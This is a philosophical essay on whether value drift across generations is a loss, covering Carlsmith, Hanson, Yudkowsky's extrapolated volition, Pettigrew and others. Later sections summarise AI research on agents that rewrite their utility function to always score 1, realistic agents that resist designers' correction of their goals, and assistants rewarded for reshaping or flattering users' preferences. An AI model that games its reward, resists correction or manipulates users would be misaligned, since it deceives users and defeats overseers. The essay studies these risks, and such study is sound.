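In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies to Hanson's charge of othering. He takes Hanson to be saying that future AIs will be more like us than people fear and future humans less like us than people assume, so only favouritism towards our own kind could explain fearing the AIs more than future humans. Carlsmith finds the first claim poorly supported, because an AI trained to be useful in a human economy need not share human values. The second claim interests him more, and his answer to it is the best reply yet to the argument from past generations.

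Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks did not make the future more like themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, since almost everyone is glad to have their own values. He would ask instead whether the Greeks would be glad if they knew everything we know and had thought it through, and either answer is a problem for Hanson's argument.

Suppose that people in the past would, on reflection, have endorsed the changes in values since their time. Aristotle defended slavery, but if we could explain to him why it is wrong, he might come to agree. If he had stopped later people from abolishing it, he would have been making a mistake by his own standards. In that case, the change since his time is one he would have endorsed, and it is not evidence about changes that we would reject however long we thought about them.

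Now suppose the Greeks would still be horrified. Hanson needs this answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. But then the Greeks' example shows that people who let values drift get a future that horrifies them even when they fully understand it. Carlsmith asks why that would be good. He says that if we care about the future and expect drift to make it worthless to us, we have a reason to exert more control over it.

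The real Greeks probably fall somewhere in between. They might have come to agree with us about slavery but never forgiven us for abandoning their gods. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified they would be. But a mixed answer still doesn't support the argument, because the changes the Greeks would have endorsed are no precedent for unwelcome drift, and the remaining changes are losses by their standards.

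Hanson could reply that he never called drift good. The dilemma refutes the claim that we should welcome our replacement because the Greeks should have welcomed theirs. It is a weaker objection to the view that drift is "ok (if not ideal)", especially when that view is combined with the claim about cost. A defender of Hanson could also use the Greeks to argue from fairness. If every generation were entitled to fix the values of later ones, the first generation able to do it would have done so, and we might still be keeping slaves. We can't object to that and claim the same right for ourselves.

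This is a better argument than the appeal to our own gladness, but it has limits. The Greeks were limited by their means, not by respect for us, and Carlsmith wonders how hard they tried to shape later values and how far they succeeded. Fairness might also permit a rule that every generation could accept, such as letting later people change their values but not drift into a world of joyless work. Carlsmith likewise does not want to lock in today's particular values, because that would rule out improvements we would endorse on reflection.

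Carlsmith concedes that Hanson has a point. He feels some discomfort at the thought of controlling later people's values, even when he stipulates that uncontrolled drift would lead to a future he would find horrifying or meaningless. He thinks work on giving AIs the right values should cause the same discomfort.

Carlsmith does reject one way of explaining it. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone diverts it to a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral duties. This does not brainwash Sally, because she never exists. Influencing which people are created is therefore different from altering the minds of people who already exist. But Carlsmith adds that present methods of training AI look much less like choosing a button, and raise more serious worries about brainwashing. The same is true of most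 ways of keeping human values fixed. A government that wanted its citizens to hold today's values in a thousand years would have to shape the values of children already born, in every generation, and punish those who grew up to disagree.

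## The view that it depends on how the values change

Some participants in the dispute hold that whether a change in values is a loss depends on how it comes about. They take further the thought that a government that punished children for growing up to disagree would be doing something wrong even if it was protecting excellent values. On this view, some changes are learning and others are loss. Speed is at most a poor sign of which is which, since a person can learn something important in an afternoon and a firm can spend forty years wearing down its workers' interest in anything but work.

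Two comments under Nesov's 2010 post express the view. One commenter granted that value drift is, literally speaking, bad, but expected to revise their own values in light of future events and said that doing so was already part of what they valued. They wanted people who had seen the future and thought about it to make the decisions there, and saw no reason why dying before then should change that. Another commenter thought our values better than our ancestors' because we have better information. This commenter argued that our ancestors condemned lending at interest but would have changed their minds if they had seen how well loans work. The commenter hoped that human values would keep changing, and suspected that Goertzel and Hanson hoped for the same and did not really welcome random drift.

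As with the medieval moralist, this may be only a change of belief about loans. A defender of the outcome view made a similar reply, distinguishing what a person ultimately prefers from how that person estimates which plan is best. The commenter doubted that anyone could sort human values so neatly into ends and means. The commenter who wanted to learn from the future doesn't need to sort them, and could accept a change even in ultimate values if it came from looking and reflecting.

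### Why drift can look like progress

The post *Value evolution* describes an appealing story in which morality has improved because people have become smarter and have moved closer to "reflective equilibrium", a state in which their principles fit their judgements about particular cases. The steady movement of earlier people's values towards ours does little to support this story because, as a participant in the 2010 discussion observed, a random walk would look the same to anyone at the end of it.

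The square-root rule for random walks supports this. If values take one random step per generation, people 200 generations ago would typically be about 14 steps from us, people 100 generations ago 10 steps, and people 25 generations ago 5 steps. On average, each generation is closer to us than the one before, even though nobody has learned anything.

The same participant accepted that some of the change was learning. For example, punishing witches would make more sense if witches really did use demonic powers to hurt people. But our ancestors would have rejected many of our other views even if they had known everything we know. To tell the two kinds of change apart, we need a test that does more than compare past values with our own.

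### Would the earlier people have approved?

The most common test, which Carlsmith used for the Greeks, is whether the earlier people would have approved on reflection. Yudkowsky (2004) developed an elaborate version of this test in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, as a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do.

Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and anyone who hands him box A is not really helping him. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes one day to hate nobody. If he became that person, he would be horrified by his earlier plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's "volition", meaning what he would want if he understood himself and his situation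 better, does not include killing Steve.

The coherent extrapolated volition of humanity is what people would agree they wanted "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had spent longer growing up together. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work this out because he did not trust its programmers, himself included, to write down the right moral principles. He thought people today probably tolerate something as bad as slavery without noticing. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

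The abolition of slavery shows how hard the test is to apply. Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 seeing America in 2000. The abolitionists would be glad that slavery had ended, but most would be disgusted by marriages between black and white people, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake if it led to this. The test concerns what they would think after reflection, so their first reaction would not settle the matter. If their disgust rested on false beliefs about race, learning the truth might remove it.

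The answer also depends on which of the earlier people we ask. Enslaved people needed little reflection to approve of abolition. A slaveholder who believed that black people could not look after themselves was wrong about the facts and might have changed his mind. Another slaveholder may have understood exactly what he was doing and preferred the money. Abolition was a loss by his values, and perhaps no amount of reflection would have changed that.

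In such conflicts, Yudkowsky thinks a strong and settled wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. But he admits that most people might turn out to be selfish even after reflection, and that the AI might then produce rules the rest would find appalling. So a change that passes the test may still not be good by a particular person's values.

Anyone who uses the test must also say whose approval counts when there are many small changes. Suppose each generation works ten minutes a day longer than its parents did, and the parents, after careful thought, approve. After 48 generations, an eight-hour day has become a sixteen-hour one, which would probably appal the first generation. A generation that reflected thoroughly might foresee this result, but it would object only if it still disliked the idea of a sixteen-hour day, and each generation would dislike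 it a little less.

If the parents' approval is enough, a series of endorsed changes can end in something like the drudgery Bostrom describes. If the first generation's approval is necessary, the test is a fixed standard, and those who use it will agree with Nesov that the sixteen-hour day is a loss. To differ from both of the other views, the middle view would have to require the first generation's approval but allow that generation to change what it approves of through reflection.

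### Reasons and pressure

Another test is what caused the change. People who changed their values because they came across good reasons learned something, while those who changed because of pressure from employers, rulers or competitors probably didn't. One forum participant gives the example of jingoism, which leaders who want power often stir up. The same person suggests that the value people place on a successful career, beyond the money and the enjoyment of the work, is largely an irrational desire that employers have instilled. Pressure can change values very slowly, so a gradual change doesn't necessarily involve learning.

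Abolition is a mixed case. Former slaves published accounts of their lives, and campaigners argued from scripture and natural rights. But in the United States, ending slavery also took a civil war, and many white Southerners accepted it because they had lost the war. Hanson, who denies that reasoning had much to do with past changes in values, would presumably put more weight on the war.

Another problem with the test is that people can reason their way to terrible conclusions. Earlier defenders of American slavery had often called it a necessary evil, but from the 1830s some Southern politicians offered their audiences many reasons for thinking it a positive good. Those reasons were bad because they rested on falsehoods about the enslaved people, so the test has to require good reasons. To decide which reasons are good, we have to go back to asking what people would think if they were better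 informed.

People can also adopt a value under pressure and later find reasons that support it. A slaveholder's grandson might have opposed slavery at first because it was illegal and his neighbours opposed it, and only later understood why it was wrong. If we judged his value by how he acquired it, the pressure would count against it, even though he could by then defend it with reasons.

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book on how people acquire values, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) raises a puzzle about changing one's values for a reason. If the new values are continuous with the old ones, it is unclear whether the person has changed. If they are not, it is unclear how the old self could have had any reason to acquire them.

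Callard's answer in *Aspiration* is that people can work towards a value they only partly understand. Someone may take a music class in the hope of coming to love music, before they can say what is good about it. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic". They are defective versions of the reasons the person expects to grasp later, and the person knows this. Callard also rejects the idea that a person makes a single decision and the transformation then unfolds by itself, according to The Philosophers' Magazine's review of the book.

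*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a more hostile review, accepts that Callard has noticed something real but finds her theory "more baffling than enlightening". One of its complaints is that her learners respect what they pursue but have no desire to do it. This worry is fair for the music student, since most people who take up an instrument already enjoy some music. But her main idea doesn't require learners to be joyless, and it fills a gap in the test of approval. A person can't always judge a value fairly from outside, but an aspirant at least has some idea of what they are trying to understand.

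John Newton, an English captain of slave ships, might be an example. He became religious in 1748 but kept trading in slaves for several years, and he did not publicly condemn the trade until 1788. If he spent those decades trying to be a better Christian without knowing what that would require of him, his change of mind was a very slow case of aspiration.

Changes across generations are harder to describe in this way, because those who start the work don't live to finish it. But a society can write down an ideal that it understands badly. The founders of the United States declared that all men are created equal while some of them owned slaves, and abolitionists later cited those words against slavery. Abolition grew partly out of something the founders professed to value, though it would be a stretch to say they were aspiring to it. The change that produces Bostrom's contented drudges has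 no comparable link to earlier values, since nobody gives up friendship and art in order to understand them better.

### C. S. Lewis and the poultry-keepers

A third test is whether anyone deceived or coerced the people whose values changed. The writer C. S. Lewis had a similar concern in *The Abolition of Man*, which Carlsmith discusses at length. Lewis believed that cultures everywhere had recognised an objective moral law, which he called the Tao. A teacher who accepts this law passes on something that binds teacher and pupil alike. Lewis compared such teaching to "old birds teaching young birds to fly".

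Lewis then imagined scientists of the hundredth century who could give all later generations whatever values they chose, and who no longer believed that any moral law applied to them. He called them "conditioners" and compared them to poultry-keepers, who shape their birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. A Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet to die for one's country may believe it himself, or may only find it useful for his son to believe it. It can be hard for an outsider to tell which, but in Lewis's view the father is a conditioner only in the second case.

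Lewis's distinction concerns how teachers treat their pupils, and it is of little use in judging whether the pupils' new values are an improvement. One teacher might believe that slavery is wrong and tell her pupils so. Another might tell hers the same thing on the orders of officials who have worked out that free workers are cheaper. The second class has a complaint against its teacher, but both classes have come to hold the same correct view.

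Carlsmith thinks Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad. If there is no objective moral law, Lewis's argument would make every parent a tyrant, since parents too would be passing on values they had merely chosen. We might try to avoid this by influencing people only in ways they would endorse, but very young children have no settled values to consult. A parent who teaches a child to share can't first check whether the child, deep down, values selfishness. Carlsmith describes a young child as something between a lump of clay and a finished person, and he thinks adults are still partly unformed too.

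He also thinks that even if some values were objectively correct, it would be wrong to hold people down and rewire their brains until they agreed. In his view, it matters how people were influenced, and whether they consented, understood what they were getting into, and could have refused. He would be happy for someone to try to change his mind with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons directly, which he would strongly object to.

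These tests work well for a single conversation. Abolition is more complicated because it involved a great deal of coercion, nearly all of it directed at slaveholders' actions. The victorious army forced them to free the people they had enslaved, but did not try to alter the slaveholders' brains. Carlsmith argues that even altering someone's brain can be justified in an extreme case. In his example, a Nazi is about to kill five children, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him with a dart that will make him permanently kind. Carlsmith would shoot because the Nazi is about to commit murder. He would not use the dart on a peaceful neighbour who merely had odd values, such as a love of paperclips.

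Owning people is a similar kind of violation, so forcing slaveholders to stop was justified whether or not they learned anything from it. A change can therefore involve justified coercion without the people coerced learning anything. Slavery would have done much worse on these tests. Many Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. If such laws had gradually produced a population content to be owned, the change might have taken centuries, but it would still have depended on keeping people ignorant.

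### A fixed standard that favours growth

Someone who holds the outcome view can accept most of this, because a fixed set of values can favour change. A mother's wish that her daughter learn to think for herself can stay the same for twenty years while the daughter's opinions keep changing. Similarly, if we value learning, a future in which everyone thinks exactly as we do now will be a poor one by our own values. In the 2010 discussion, someone replied to the commenter who had written about lending at interest that if you want future people to differ from present ones, that wish is already one of your values.

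Values can also change inside a world whose overall direction stays fixed. The defender of Nesov's argument who described a singleton added that changes in people's values under this single authority might make the world better by the original values. People could found religions and abandon them, or come to love things we have never heard of. The authority would step in only if the world as a whole was going to get worse by that standard. Yudkowsky described a similar future he would like to live in, where the AI sets a few background rules that people can understand and does not arrange the details of anyone's life.

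The views still differ over who decides the future's direction. In the singleton's world, people's new values shape their own lives but not the direction of the world as a whole. The commenter who wanted to learn from the future wanted those who had seen it to make the decisions, presumably including decisions about its direction. A fixed standard could allow this too, by ranking highest whatever those people decided after enough reflection, but then we would be agreeing to their decision before we knew what it was.

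Yudkowsky took this risk seriously. He was certain that something about a good future would horrify us, just as our own time would horrify people from the eighteenth century. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. That would protect us from a disaster, but one person's shock might also prevent a change that everyone would later have been glad of.

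In a later forum discussion about AI, a commenter argued that unreflective change can bring losses even when it is an improvement. The commenter thought it plausible that the social changes of the past few centuries, such as new kinds of jobs, compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and declining religion, had altered values in unendorsed ways more than AI would. They saw no principled reason to expect the earlier changes to be good and those from AI to be bad. They thought both would probably be good on average if they did not prevent something better, which was letting our values change in whatever way we would most endorse.

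Suppose, for illustration, that the future is worth 60 by our considered standard if nobody's values ever change, 80 if they change without much thought, and 100 if they change through the best reflection we could manage. Unreflective change is then 20 points better than no change and 20 points worse than the best reflective change, so Hanson could correctly point to a gain and Nesov to a loss.

The comparison between AI and past social change was only an impression, and the commenter was thinking of AI that tries to avoid disrupting people's values. But the point about loss does not depend on that comparison. If the better path was never open to us, we lost nothing by not taking it, and nobody could have asked people in 1800 to pause industrialisation until they had finished reflecting on it.

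### Where reflection might lead

All this assumes that reflection leads to a particular set of values. If a machine's goal is written into its code, we could give it more knowledge and intelligence without changing the goal. But people's values are mixed up with their beliefs, habits and moods, and reflection is supposed to make the mixture consistent. Different ways of reflecting might produce different values.

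One philosopher who finds this approach attractive imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no false statements or errors of logic. An altruist who learns that the novel would convert them too might regard it as brainwashing, or as a glimpse of something they have been missing. After reading it they would certainly take the second view, but that can't show that the second view is right. And if ideal reflection requires having read everything, it requires having read this novel.

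The order of experiences could matter as well. Suppose a woman starts at 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 that measures how much she cares about strangers compared with her family. Reading about a distant famine moves her halfway from her current score to 10, and nursing a sick parent moves her halfway to 0. If she reads first, she goes up to 7 and then down to 3.5, which leaves her mostly devoted to her family. If she nurses first, she goes down to 2 and then up to 6, which leaves her leaning towards strangers.

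Repeating both experiences for ever would not help, because she would end up swinging between about 3.3 and 6.7. Her starting point matters less than the order. If she had begun at 8, she would have ended at 4.5 or 7, so a difference of 4 at the start shrinks to 1. The model is crude, and a wise person might learn to give each experience its proper weight whatever the order. But what weight is proper is itself a question of value, the kind that reflection was supposed to answer.

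We could let people choose their own way of reflecting. If they choose by their present values, a mistake in those values may go uncorrected. If they choose as they would after reflecting properly, we already need to know what reflecting properly is. Requiring a method that people would approve of after using it doesn't help much, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably be grateful for the brainwashing.

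Most reasonable ways of reflecting may lead to roughly the same conclusions, at least on some questions. Slavery is an encouraging case, since Quakers, Enlightenment philosophers and people who had escaped slavery all came to condemn it from different starting points. It is also an easy case, because so much of its defence rested on false claims. Different ways of reflecting may not all lead to the same answer on how much we should care about strangers compared with our own children, or whether a world of blissful solitude would be better than one with friendship and grief.

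If the routes diverge, two futures could each result from endorsed change, and each might look like a serious loss from the standpoint of the other. Yudkowsky foresaw that different starting definitions of volition might settle into different final ones, each the best by its own criterion. He was prepared to accept any of them as long as the result was a good place to live. "Good" here can't mean good by the final definition, since every final definition would pass by its own criterion, so he must have been relying on some judgement we can make now.

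His paper also contains a more cautious rule for when the results of reflection are hard to predict. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant descendants will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we could not understand. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a good reason not to let anyone destroy all of it. Later in the paper he stopped treating the rule as part of the basic design, because he feared that demanding so much agreement would make the programmers' own mistakes too hard to correct. The rule is still sensible advice for people who don't know what they will value after reflection. They can preserve friendship and art without being sure that their descendants will want them, but if they let friendship and art disappear, their descendants may never be able to find out.

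## Whether values are judged by a fixed or a moving standard

Nesov wrote in 2010 that value drift would leave the future unoptimised. One reader objected that "optimised" means nothing until we say by whose values. They thought a drifted future would be worse by the old values, better by the new ones and not the best possible by either. If the objection is right, anyone who calls that future "worse" without saying by whose values has mistaken their own preferences for a fact about the future.

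The word does need a standard, but Nesov's argument already had one, the values of the people making it. Anyone who asks whether a future is good is judging it by some standard, and keeps using that standard when describing people who hold a different one. A pacifist can say, without contradicting herself, that the members of a warrior society think raiding is glorious and that raiding is wrong. In the same way, she can agree that a future whose values have drifted is better by those new values without counting this in its favour.

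Someone who thinks it matters that people get what they want may prefer a moving standard, which scores each period by the values people hold in it. But she is still relying on her own view of what makes a period good, even though that view defers to other people's. If people in 2500 are sure that slavery is good in every century, she will agree with them about 2500 but disagree with them about 2000, because most people in 2000 thought slavery was wrong.

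### What "our values" refers to

Suppose a woman's will leaves her piano to "the head teacher of my old school", and Mrs Patel has that job when the woman writes it. If the phrase means whoever has the job when the woman dies, the piano may go to a stranger. If it means whoever had the job when she wrote the will, Mrs Patel gets the piano even if she has since retired. Philosophers call the second use "rigid" because the phrase keeps referring to the same person whatever situation we describe.

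"Our values" can be read in either way. It can mean "whatever people value at the time", which works like the job title, or "what we actually value now", which works like Mrs Patel's name. If everyone came to enjoy cruelty, cruelty would be good on the first reading and as bad as ever on the second. The 2013 reply, which called our values a fixed idea, used the second reading.

A common illustration is a pill that would make a peaceful man want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want anyone to die and can see that he would become a killer. He knows he would then enjoy killing and be getting what he wanted, but that makes the pill worse to him, because he cares about the people he would kill. Satisfying whatever desires he happens to have is at most a small part of what he cares about. If it were all he cared about, he ought to take the pill whenever the new desire would be easy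 to satisfy.

In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1989) defines a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He notes that this leaves several questions open, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. The standard can move if "we" means whoever is alive at the time, because what is valuable can then change whenever people's dispositions change. It is fixed if "we" means people as they actually are now, though they may not all have the same dispositions. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, considers what such theories should say if people's responses don't converge.

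Making the phrase "what we actually value now" rigid lets us deny that cruelty would become good if people came to love it, but it doesn't show that our present values are the right standard. People who had all taken the pill could use the same phrase, correctly following the same rule of language, and it would refer to killing. The rule therefore can't reassure us if we worry that our own values might be as bad as theirs.

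### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

A program that can edit its own code faces a choice like the one about the pill. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that chooses, at every step, both an ordinary action and the utility function it will have at the next step. The utility function scores how things are going from 0 to 1. The agent tries to get the highest total score over time, with later steps counting for less.

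One example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. It discovers a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future.

If the program scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, it will use the bug, because always scoring 1 gives the highest possible total, which is 10 if each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Everitt and his colleagues call such an agent "hedonistic". Afterwards the program has no reason to try to win at chess, and in the worst case its only goal is to survive so that it keeps getting the perfect score.

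A "realistic" agent judges the future by its present utility function and correctly predicts that a new one would change its behaviour. It foresees that it would stop trying to win, so it keeps its goal. An "ignorant" agent also uses its present utility function, but assumes that it will act as before however it modifies itself. It is therefore indifferent to the change and might make it by accident. The man who refuses the pill is realistic, whereas an ignorant version of him might swallow it, believing he would stay peaceful.

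Hibbard had already proved, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only when its present utility function rates the modification as a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues strengthened the result by proving that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, any changes it makes to itself will be harmless as judged by its original goal, even if it breaks ties at random.

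The proof assumes a fixed standard, so it can't be used to argue for one. Everitt and his colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function, and they admit that it is "nearly tautological" for realistic agents to do well on that measure. The hedonistic agent does perfectly by its own measure. The theorem shows which agents will keep their original goals, but we have to decide separately whether they should.

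People sometimes shouldn't judge values by a fixed standard. If designers give a realistic agent the wrong goal and later try to correct it, the agent will resist because the correction looks like a loss by its current goal. An agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people want has a similar problem, since it would rather become an agent that has stopped learning. People who judge everything by a fixed standard could resist correction in the same way, unless the standard favours correcting mistakes.

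### Scoring two futures

The choice of standard can change which future is judged better. In a new hypothetical pair, Future A leaves people's values as they are, and Future B changes them.

| | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| Score by present values | 10 | 2 |
| Score by the changed values | 1 | 9 |

We can judge them by the values people hold at the start, by those they hold at the end, or by the sum of the two scores.

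| Standard | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| Values held at the start | 10 | 2 |
| Values held at the end | 10 | 9 |
| Sum of the two | 20 | 11 |

Future A scores 10 by the values held at the end because nobody's values change there. The second table leaves out its score of 1 because nobody in Future A ever holds the values that would give it that score. If we counted the changed values anyway, on the grounds that people might have come to hold them, each future would total 11.

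Future A wins by all three standards, but its lead is 8 points by the first and only 1 by the second. Suppose the people in Future B were a little easier to please and gave it a score of 12. Future B would then win by the values held at the end, though it would be no better by ours. Anyone who could shape later people's values could keep raising the score this way without improving their world.

The second and third standards also depend on a common unit. Pettigrew (2018) discusses this problem in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book about how to make decisions when your values may change. The numbers that represent a person's preferences are like degrees on a thermometer, and we can change the scale without changing the preferences. If we double the scores given by the changed values, Future A gets 2 and Future B gets 18, but the people in Future B still want the same things. Future B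 now wins by 18 to 10 on the values held at the end, and the sums are equal at 20.

The score by present values is still 10 to 2, because that comparison uses only one set of values. A fixed standard loses this advantage if "our values" means the combined values of many people who disagree, because combining them also requires a common unit.

### Being glad afterwards

We can't choose between the two futures in the example by asking whether the people who end up living in each one approve of it, because both groups do. The people in Future A prefer it by 10 to 2, and the people in Future B prefer theirs by 9 to 1.

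Carlsmith gives a more extreme case, in which by some horrible mistake we set in motion a future full of beings who want as much suffering as possible. These beings would be glad that we hadn't taken more control of later values, because more control would have meant less suffering. Their approval would be sincere and well informed, but it would give us no reason to think we did well.

Similar reasoning goes wrong in ordinary life. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus and is deciding whether to become pregnant now or in three months. If she doesn't wait, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. She would also come to love that child and would not want to have had a different one. She could therefore reason that she will be glad she went ahead, but almost everyone will agree that she should wait.

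Pettigrew argues that Deborah should ask how well things will have gone after each choice, by the values she would have at the time. Instead, she asks how her later self would rate this child against another, by values she will have only if she has this one. If she would love either child equally, her later selves don't favour either choice, so her present wish for a healthy child should decide it. In the table, the people in Future B make Deborah's mistake when they compare the 9 they give their own future with the 1 they would give Future A. On Pettigrew's account, they should compare their 9 with the 10 that people in Future A would give Future A.

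Regret can be just as misleading. Pettigrew imagines a café that offers two set menus, each starting with a pill. The first pill makes you love lemon sorbet (worth, say, 8 to you) and love chocolate ice cream even more (9), and the dessert is sorbet. The second makes you hate sorbet (−9) and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less (−8), and the dessert is chocolate ice cream. The first menu is obviously better, even though you will wish afterwards that you had got the other dessert, whereas after the second you will be relieved that you didn't.

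Approval is even weaker evidence when someone has arranged it. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew considers nudges that lead people to make choices that change their values. One test of such a nudge is whether the people nudged judge it legitimate afterwards. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had already pointed out that they may approve only because the nudge changed their values.

### Averaging over a life

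Pettigrew's own proposal is a compromise between a fixed and a moving standard. In a short piece, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he says he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. The present self decides on behalf of all of them, rather like the chief executive of a company.

In one of his examples, Aneri has to choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She now values conformity only slightly more than directing her own work, so police work would frustrate her. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. As a police officer she would come to value conformity much more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

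Suppose, with invented numbers, that conservation scores 6 by Aneri's present values, which would not change if she chose it. Police work scores 3 by her present values and 7 by the values she would acquire. Conservation is then better by 6 to 3 if only her present values count, but police work is better by 7 to 6 if only her later values do. Pettigrew would take a weighted average. With equal weights, police work scores 5, which is less than conservation's 6. It scores higher than conservation only if her present values get less than a quarter of the weight.

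Pettigrew rejects the simpler rule of adding up how satisfied a person would be at each moment by the values they held at that moment. That rule works for matters of taste. If you like lemon sorbet on Mondays and chocolate on Fridays, you should order chocolate for Friday, because you have wanted to enjoy your dessert all along. But if the rule applied to everything, people should accept any change in their values, however drastic, that left them even slightly more satisfied. Pettigrew doubts that someone willing to do this could be said to value anything.

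He suggests giving more weight to selves that are closely connected to the present one, through shared memories and beliefs, shared values, or sacrifices one made for the other. It isn't obvious how to extend this to distant generations. They won't share our memories, or our values if theirs have drifted far enough, so the first two grounds would give them very little weight. An average that gives them almost no weight is nearly the same as a fixed standard. The third ground might give them more weight if we had made sacrifices for them.

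Pettigrew also admits that his rule can give different results depending on how finely we describe the possible outcomes. He proposes describing them in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. Aneri could perhaps do this for two careers, but nobody could do it for a civilisation in a million years' time, because we don't know what its people will care about.

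Pettigrew considers the objection that a person's present values already include how much they want to defer to their later ones, so there is nothing left to average. He replies that his theory is about the values we should use to make decisions, which are different from what we value at a given time. But someone still has to set the weights before choosing, and will then score every future by the same formula. That formula is also a fixed standard, though it gives later people a say.

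### An assistant that can change what people want

The same problem arises for anyone designing a machine to serve people whose wishes it can influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that calming her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice would then eat badly and feel satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

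Their model extends the Markov decision process, a standard tool in which a system repeatedly observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward. The extension adds the person's "cognitive state", which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and lets the system's actions change it. Each cognitive state has its own way of scoring the same events. When one plan is best by every scoring the person could come to have, it doesn't matter which we use. Carroll and his colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no plan is best by all of them.

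In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first Bob would score this at −100, but once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he would score it at 100 each time. If the system scores each step by Bob's values at that step, converting him becomes worthwhile from the third step onwards. If it uses his original values throughout, it leaves him alone. But if Bob had been a conspiracy theorist to begin with, a system using his original values would keep him one, and would convert him back if he ever stopped believing the theories.

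Carroll and his colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | What the system tries to achieve | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The best score at each step by the person's values at that step | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The best score for the whole history by the person's values at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so almost any influence can pay |
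| Initial reward | The best score for the whole history by the person's values at the start | It can entrench mistaken values, or make the person miserable later |
| Natural shifts reward | The best score by the values the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people improve further, and can still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without altering how the person's values would have developed | Often the system can do little or nothing |
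| Myopic reward | The best score for the next step only | It can favour quick tricks such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | The best score by one set of values that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which values are correct |
| ParetoUD | A plan at least as good as inaction by every set of values the person could reach, with no acceptable plan that improves on it by one set without being worse by another | Often only inaction qualifies |

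Real-time and final reward are moving standards, and they share the weakness of scoring by the values held at the end. Carroll and his colleagues prove a version of this for real-time reward. In their simplified setting, a person starts with one set of values and may change permanently to a second. If the person could be more satisfied in the long run with the new values than with the old ones, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change.

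The choice between a fixed and a moving standard matters for a civilisation with a long future. Suppose our world could be worth at most 10 points per period to people like us, while people with different values could live in a world worth 11 points per period to them. Suppose the change would also cause enough pain to subtract 500 points. Under a moving standard, which scores each period by the values held in it, the change would be a net loss if we had 400 periods left and a net gain if we had 1,000. But by our own values, the new world could be worth nothing in every period.

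Initial reward is a fixed standard, and its flaws are less obvious. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant could encourage him to become one, but he would then hate the life and score each further step of it at −10. An assistant that used his original values would still keep him writing for ever. So an assistant using a fixed standard may encourage people to change their values if the change leads to what they originally valued most. It can also make later people wretched if the original values gave no weight to their happiness. Most people's values do give it weight, so a future full of Dereks would score badly by ours.

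Carroll and his colleagues include Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition under privileged reward. They agree that privileging one set of values is fine if the set is good, but their mathematics can't identify a good set. They point out that exactly the same numbers fit a different story about Bob, in which the influence seems to do him good, so education and indoctrination can look identical in the model.

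If values will drift to those of Future B unless someone prevents it, the most cautious objective, ParetoUD, forbids preventing it, because that would lower the score by the changed values from 9 to 1. If values will stay the same unless someone changes them, ParetoUD forbids changing them, because that would lower the score by present values from 10 to 2. In both cases the rule favours what would have happened anyway, so it doesn't help people decide whether to let values drift.

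Some existing systems come close to the riskier objectives. Carroll and his colleagues compare real-time reward to recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time. They compare final reward to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge answers after reading them, so a chatbot can do well by flattering its judges or hiding information from them. These comparisons are approximate. The paper's main examples are deliberately simple, and they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would.

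### What a fixed standard leaves out

A fixed standard lets us call a future with drifted values bad even if its inhabitants disagree, but it gives them no reason to share our judgment. If they came to love their joyless work, they could accept that their world scores badly by our values and still see no reason to change it.

Whether they would be making a mistake depends on an old dispute about morality and reason. The philosopher Michael Smith (1989), writing in the same symposium as Lewis, argues that we can make sense of moral disapproval only if we think a bad person is failing to respond to good reasons. For example, it may be a principle of reason that you have some reason to relieve another person's pain if you can. Someone who accepted the facts and still felt no inclination to help would then be irrational, like someone who wants to get well but does not want to take the medicine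 that would cure him.

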